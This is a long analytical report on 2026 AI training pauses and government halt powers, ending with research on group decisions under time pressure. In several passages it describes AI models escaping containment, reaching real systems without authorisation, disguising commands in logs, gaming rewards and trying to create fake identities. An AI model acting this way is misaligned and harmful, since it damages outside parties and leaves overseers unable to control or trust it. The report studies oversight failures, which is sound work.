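The new arrangements failed within a month. On 20 September an OpenAI model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

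OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, as saying on X that all use of the company's most capable models remained stopped while it hardened its systems. The pause therefore probably interrupted the large training run that OpenAI had restarted in August.

Kahn concludes that the improvements after July were insufficient. That is true of containment, but detection had improved a great deal. In the earlier case, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decisive stop, and the agents broke into another company. In September the monitors detected the problem within minutes, and the reported harm was some unauthorised questions to a chatbot. The weak point was now the stop itself. OpenAI's published account of its August restart covers isolation, monitoring and model behaviour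 but doesn't mention a live trial of the automatic shutdown.

The September incident may also have been larger than OpenAI reported. Kahn writes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

For its second restart, OpenAI required both proof that it had closed the gap and further red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it used its strongest models for these attacks. On 23 October it resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, this time with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This was four weeks after it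 announced the pause, twice the length of the first one.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own models. On 23 July Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing transcripts of what its models had done during tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

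The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that an outside testing organisation's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic still treats the models' behaviour as a fault. Its preliminary finding is that they explained away signs that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

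Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the intrusions as they happened. The company had spent much of the spring strengthening its security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It watched some high-risk tests live and, for the rest, had software check a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic could presumably have cut off the outside testers' access to the model at any moment if someone had told it there was a reason to.

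Separately, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity tests, for which it had deliberately given models internet access. Most of the actions were by Claude Mythos 5, and the 19 included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

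Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused "higher-risk" RL environments, the simulated tasks in which unreleased models practise. Nolan (2026) reports this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's description. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until better monitoring software was ready.

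The evaluations resumed under new conditions. Anthropic built a filter that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes. It also searched recent internal transcripts and found setup errors that models had exploited, but no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. Outside testers must now check that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model plainly what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also confirm that the tasks can be solved. OpenAI's experience supports this last rule. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

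Anthropic did not disclose its pauses while they were under way. When OpenAI announced its own pause in mid-August, Anthropic's position was that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some RL for several weeks over the past month or so. It said it had wanted time to install live monitoring and harden its sandboxes, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This disclosure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position, and part of its RL may still have been paused when it took that position.

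Anthropic had interrupted training work twice earlier in the year, attracting much less attention. In February it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that produced them. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. Staff could order both halts early and with little loss because the company kept its saved copies and knew what it wanted to fix.

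The April work also exposed a weakness similar to OpenAI's on 27 June. In some cases, Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged a faulty environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

### Who made the decisions?

Neither company has said in its published accounts of the summer who ordered its halts or approved its restarts. OpenAI says its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. A spokesperson said on 24 July that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", a board committee (Fortune, 2026). The technical report says the investigation and repairs were subject to review through OpenAI's usual safety governance. It describes the general duties of that committee and of the internal Safety Advisory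 Group, but doesn't say when either body met, what it saw or whether it voted on anything.

The committee therefore had some role in supervising the investigation. It is not known whether it had any part in the stop on 19 July, the two-week pause or the restart on 28 August. It almost certainly had no part in the 27 June decision, since even the leaders handling the next incident hadn't heard about the message board.

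Anthropic's post does not say who decided on the pauses. It credits the security team with directing the spring effort and otherwise uses "we". It does not mention the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer in connection with the pauses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may well have made the decision, since the company's policy gives them authority over training, but the post does not confirm this.

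Outside investigators might have filled the gap at OpenAI, but it was not part of their assignment. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, which excluded the sightings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says it formally began on 26 June, but nearly every transcript the team reviewed dates from 7 July or later.

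METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except in the places it marks. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing choices. Its conclusions about the agents seem sound. But METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check it, so the public account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

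METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained places where an agent had successfully disguised a command it had run, though always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records. Even so, an oversight body that relies on transcripts to decide whether a model is safe to restart should ask which copy it is reading and whether the model could have altered it.

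At the end of August, Anthropic was planning a similar review with METR. OpenAI had already published its own by then, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### How the two responses compare

| | OpenAI, May–August | Anthropic, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May | Staff found the intrusions by reviewing past transcripts |
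| Time from first sign to halt | About 54 days to the stop on 19 July, with a short interruption in early July | The same day that the review began |
| Scope | Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools; RL on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments |
| Length | Two weeks for RL; until 28 August for the largest run | Brief for internal evaluations; several weeks for RL environments |
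| Restart conditions | Stronger isolation and monitoring, checked for each piece of work; further evidence of good behaviour for the largest run | Live monitoring and stronger sandboxes; new rules for outside testers; manual review of some environments |
| Stated cost | "Significant cost and delays", with no total | No figure |

Comparing Anthropic's same-day halt with OpenAI's 54 days flatters Anthropic, because its count starts when it began looking for intrusions, and its August account gives no dates for them. People at OpenAI saw the problem and did not stop it, so a faster decision-maker would have helped there in June. That would not have helped Anthropic, where nobody was watching. Anthropic needed someone to read the transcripts before a competitor's embarrassment forced it to.

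Once Anthropic did look, it stopped first and investigated afterwards. OpenAI investigated before stopping on 27 June and again on 19 July, when it took five and a half hours to stop. Anthropic had an easier choice, because OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had shown how badly such a test could go. This is a strong practical argument for companies to tell each other about incidents quickly. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in the day after it made the connection, but it was slower to disclose other incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that it withheld a case in which agents had taken over a wiki page to communicate, while it dealt with the fallout from the break-in.

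Neither company's pause took a product away from customers, so both were among the less disruptive kinds of halt. They delayed work and took up staff time, and some press reports exaggerated these effects at Anthropic. Anthropic had moved 150 product engineers to security work during the spring, but ITPro presented the transfer as part of the response to the summer's incidents. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

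OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The pause lasted two weeks, but this expense continues for as long as the monitors run. Neither company has quantified any other running cost.

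## How can a government order a halt, and what happened when the United States did?

The pauses of July and August 2026 were the companies' own decisions and did not affect customers' products. On 12 June, the US government had made Anthropic switch off two models that people were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States had no law written for halting an AI model, so officials first asked Anthropic to act and then used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. By Anthropic's account, nine hours passed between the first official phone call and the loss of access.

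Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable would have given any member of the public something close to Mythos.

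### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon researchers were stress-testing Fable the week it was released. They found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

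At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The times below are Eastern. The 5:21 p.m. entry comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Friday 12 June | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and ask it to pull Fable | An administration official, in Axios |
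| 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models | A source at Anthropic, in Axios |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out with both models still available | Follows from the 1 p.m. call |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access | Axios |

The White House and Anthropic's side disagree about how long officials had been asking the company to cooperate. Senior White House officials told Politico that they spent hours urging Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic's side says the government had never told the company it saw a national security threat before making the 90-minute demand.

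Whichever version is right, relations between Anthropic and the administration had been tense for weeks. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic says the company revoked this access without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials may therefore have had export controls in mind before Jassy called, which would help explain how they produced a signed letter within about a day.

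Accounts differ on whether the government approved Fable's release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, while a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Ten days before the halt order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and under such a system a company can easily take a lack of objection as approval.

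Anthropic learned during the day what worried the government, but it apparently never received the government's evidence in writing and had to infer that the order was based on Amazon's report. Anthropic's source says that the 1 p.m. caller spoke of a "national security threat" and gave no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei called it minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic denies refusing, but it acknowledged in a statement that night that the government had given it verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

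The accounts also conflict over how quickly officials reached Amodei. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official told Fox Business that the company had described him as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic says there was no retreat and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Those executives may not have included Amodei, so both accounts could be partly true. Even by the source's account, making contact took up to a sixth of the 90 minutes. None of these accounts mentions Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

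Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but a proper fix was probably impossible in an afternoon, since the eventual one required Anthropic to train a new classifier. A cruder restriction might have been possible, because Fable already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could in principle have sent all requests about software flaws there for a few days. This would have annoyed programmers, but most other users would have kept Fable. Neither side's published account of that Friday mentions such an offer.

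### Why an order about foreigners switched the models off for everyone

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. The term includes people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. American export law treats giving controlled technology to such a person as an export to their home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export", even if both parties are in the same room. According to Herrera and Nolan, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

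Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that the rule could also reach people who used the models indirectly, through another company's software. In that case, the developer may know which business is sending the requests but not which of its employees wrote them. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could be sure of obeying it only by cutting everyone off, whereas a company already able to sort its users by nationality would have had other choices.

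The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that such controls could prevent some of the researchers needed to fix a model from accessing it.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could use Opus 4.8 instead. But Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, told a court that losing Fable was making its business less viable. Nolan quotes a British MP, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model.

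### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, but talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government's first condition for restoring access was safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts believe no developer can build such safeguards.

The talks went better once people other than Amodei led them. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction.

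On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That order is understandable because the government could name every organisation that would have Mythos 5.

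Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither condition includes a measurable test, so Anthropic can't predict which future jailbreak would bring the controls back.

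Anthropic also publicly promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic's tests after the shutdown support its claim that the jailbreak was minor. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response did not match the findings.

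### The export-control letter

Commerce did not publish its June letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model.

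The letter relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS had never before applied the first provision to all foreigners worldwide, including those from allied countries.

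The bigger legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable, the model's weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access under those rules. That suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked the power it claimed five months later.

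Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can send the model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument by comparing it with the treatment of ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that programmers write, can be a deemed export, but giving them the machine-readable version is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source. If that possibility doesn't make the machine-readable version a controlled export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

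Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, since export law covers information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This might justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for a ban on all foreign use. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular answers.

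Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling on these questions less likely. The legal doubts would have mattered little to a board on the night the order came, because a company that considers such an order unlawful still risks penalties from the moment the letter arrives. Even an urgent court application would probably take days.

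### Evidence, hearings and restart criteria

An "is informed" letter suits officials who want to stop something the same day. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter needed neither an interagency review nor formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those three departments review ordinary licence applications. The halt therefore needed only one cabinet secretary's signature.

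The procedure gave Anthropic no published standard of evidence, no hearing before the order took effect and no stated conditions for getting the models back. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. Their twelve questions covered the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, the criteria for restoring access, and who in the administration could approve a restart.

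The government had a serious argument for moving fast. Several companies had raised concerns, including an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Officials say they asked the company to act and it declined. A hearing would have taken time, and publishing the evidence could have taught attackers the technique. Kessler denied that a phone call had decided the matter, saying the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

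He attributed that kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order. Without a written finding, outsiders can't tell what it had concluded by 12 June.

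The critics' best argument is that if other models still on sale can do the same thing, withdrawing one prevents only the extra harm it would add. In Anthropic's tests, that extra harm was close to zero for this particular technique, and on those figures even a very high probability of misuse would not have justified an 18-day shutdown. Officials may reasonably have feared that Amazon's discovery would lead to a broader jailbreak, which would change the calculation. Still, the comparison with other models was quick to check. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the capability described in the report. Government testers with access to the same models could perhaps have done a similar check before the letter went out.

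In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, accepts that the capability is real and objects mainly to the procedure. He complains that there was no published threshold, no technical finding, no independent review and no way to contest the order's scope. He adds that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while comparable models stayed available.

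Critics also worry that companies will tell the government less in future. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that hurried decisions give companies a reason to hide problems, because officials act on whatever information happens to reach them. A developer that finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model may hesitate to report it if the likely response is a ban. This is a real drawback, since officials heard about the Fable jailbreak from a company, Amazon.

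The order also gave the government's requests more weight. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the voluntary process. A request backed by that threat can delay a release without a signed order, and it leaves a court even less to review.

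Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a statutory agency with graduated remedies. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while more serious jailbreaks would call for limits on access. For an acute threat, the agency would conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have 30 days to publish written findings, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Companies could challenge the order in court.

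The lapse is a useful default because it makes the government justify a continuing halt. The 72 hours are harder to defend in the worst cases, since an attack in progress could do its damage in that time. Rasser answers that reviewers would check one specific claim against tests they had run before release. That is plausible if the agency has enough staff, but CAISI, which he would build it on, has about 30 people.

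### What other laws allow, and how quickly

Few governments have a power that works as quickly as the June letter did. The table compares the letter with the main powers and reporting duties in the European Union and the United States.

| Law or tool | Can a government use it to halt a model? | Who has to act | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Yes, by requiring a licence | The Commerce Secretary signed the June letter | Same day |
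| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No; it invites developers to share models before release | The developer, voluntarily | Up to 30 days before release |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by having a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Probably weeks or months; faster in an emergency, though this is untested |
| California's SB 53 | No; it requires incident reports | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
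| New York's RAISE Act | No; it requires incident reports | The developer | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch bill | Not law; it would make companies keep the ability to halt | Congress must pass it first | Unknown |

The European Commission has the clearest legal authority. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the broad category that includes Fable and GPT-5.6, took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, it can then request that the provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

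Article 93 puts more conditions on ordering risk reduction than on ordering withdrawal. The Commission can order measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU. The clause on withdrawal carries only the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may therefore be able to remove a model without completing a full evaluation, though a provider would surely contest this in court.

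The European Commission's AI Office intends to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice." The Commission expects to use formal powers where those dialogues fall short. It can also open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the provider then offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure with settlements in competition cases. Anthropic's June commitments to Lutnick resemble such a settlement, but they came after the shutdown.

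The formal route normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it, because the Act borrows its procedural rights from the EU's market surveillance rules. In urgent cases, authorities can act first and hear the company afterwards. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines came into force only on 10 August. A draft provided for interim measures, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, but the summary of the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* does not list them. A same-day European order is therefore legally conceivable, but the way the AI Office says it works suggests a much slower process.

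Europe's reporting deadlines are slow as well. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines are only for a first report, and the Commission would still have to decide how to respond.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives no official the power to switch a model off. The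 definition of an incident is also narrow, centring on death or injury, catastrophic harm that has already happened, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A jailbreak that hurt nobody, like the one Amazon found in Fable, would probably not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. That is a fifth of California's ordinary deadline, but the developer can still investigate before the 72 hours begin. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, so a state office that waits for a developer's report could easily learn of an incident after everyone else.

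The federal AI Kill Switch bill would require AI companies to always be able to switch off, slow down or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Members of Congress introduced the bill in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lieu, one of its advocates, said in August that he wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The article names no official who could order a company to use the switch and gives no deadline for using it. An official who wanted a model off at short notice would still need some other legal power, and in June the only one the government found was export control.

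## How do groups decide under time pressure, and where do they go wrong?

In June 2026 Anthropic's executives had 90 minutes to answer the government's demand, and in July OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their tests. Much of what psychologists know about decisions this fast comes from studying people whose jobs require them, such as fire officers and soldiers. Experienced people often handle familiar emergencies well, but a committee facing its first emergency has much less experience to draw on.

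### How experts decide quickly

The fire commanders interviewed for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) rarely compared options, although the textbook way to decide is to list the options, score each against a set of criteria and pick the highest total. The study covered 32 difficult incidents, described by 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience, and identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked. They compared two or more options at only 18. They made 122 of the 156 decisions in under a minute.

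Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. An officer sees what kind of fire it is, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this particular building and goes ahead if he foresees no trouble. Otherwise he adjusts the plan, and he turns to another only if he can't make the first one work. He therefore considers options one at a time and takes the first that will do, which may not be the best.

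One officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit the pattern of earlier fires.

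The study relied on the officers' memories, and the researchers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves because the officers rarely felt they had made a decision. The researchers also did not measure how often the officers were right. But the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparison, which should have made their result harder to get.

An AI oversight body would most resemble the officers at an oil pumping station fire that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never fought a fire like it, several departments had to work together, and at first nobody was clearly in command.

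| How officers settled a decision | Pumping station (22 decisions) | All other incidents (134 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Had to invent an option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

At the pumping station, officers conferred, took hours over some decisions and eventually brought in consultants. Klein and colleagues caution that the officers may have deliberated longer partly because they were working in a group, as well as because the fire was unfamiliar. Even so, these experienced officers became much slower at making decisions when they no longer recognised the situation.

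Teaching a committee to analyse its options formally may not help much when it has to decide very quickly. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people trained in analytical methods made better decisions when they had enough time, but not when time was short.

### When can a committee trust its instincts?

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement and Klein for studying its successes, but after several years of looking for the source of their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The work must contain regular patterns, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

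Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it. Experts who make long-range political forecasts do not meet both, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock they were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

A committee that has never halted a model has had no practice, and it would struggle to learn from practice anyway. There have been too few halts to establish which signs reliably precede harm, and a pattern found in one generation of models may not hold for the next. Feedback is also poor, because a committee that halts a model may never learn what would have happened otherwise, and nothing may go visibly wrong for weeks if it lets a dangerous model continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run, and the alert that led to the decisive stop came more than three weeks later.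 On-call engineers do see many alerts and find out how some of them end, so their instincts may deserve more weight than a director's.

Experience in a neighbouring field can mislead. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Vas Narasimhan and Ben Bernanke, who help oversee Anthropic, probably learned from their careers in the drug industry and central banking to act on incomplete evidence. That is valuable, but they would not have learned in either field which computer logs should cause alarm.

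Directors can't rely on how sure they feel, because confidence depends heavily on whether the evidence fits a consistent story, even when there is little of it. If three executives have all read the same monitoring report, their agreement may sound like independent confirmation, but the board still has only one piece of evidence.

When the available evidence predicts outcomes only weakly, fixed formulas often do better than people because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than professional judgement in 63, matched it in 65 and did worse in eight. This supports agreeing on stopping rules in advance, but these formulas draw on many similar past cases, which nobody yet has for AI halts.

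### Threat, habit and commitment

People under threat may become worse at using the information they have. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to threat by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on what they know best. They based this only on a review of earlier research.

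One prediction is that a group's response to a threat depends on where members think it comes from. If they blame outsiders and expect to win, they would rally behind their leader and play down dissent. If they blame themselves or expect to lose, the group would become less cohesive and more people would speak up. Anthropic's directors might have argued less if management had presented the June demand as a political attack rather than as a flaw in the company's safeguards. A chair should notice which description the board hears first.

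Falling back on habit can work well when the new emergency resembles an old one. But an AI company has had far more practice at keeping a service running and repairing it than at switching it off.

Later tests of threat rigidity have produced conflicting results. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes an experiment with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as most influential when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was not. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies in which feeling threatened by a disagreement was linked to clinging to one's first opinion. But Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, concluded that stress makes both leaders and members more receptive to information from others. DeBode,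 Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of work and found that researchers had often used the theory without following its core arguments. It is reasonable to prepare for threat rigidity without assuming that every frightened board will suffer from it.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, participants played an executive dividing money between two parts of a company. They gave more to a failing part if they, rather than someone else, had chosen it earlier.

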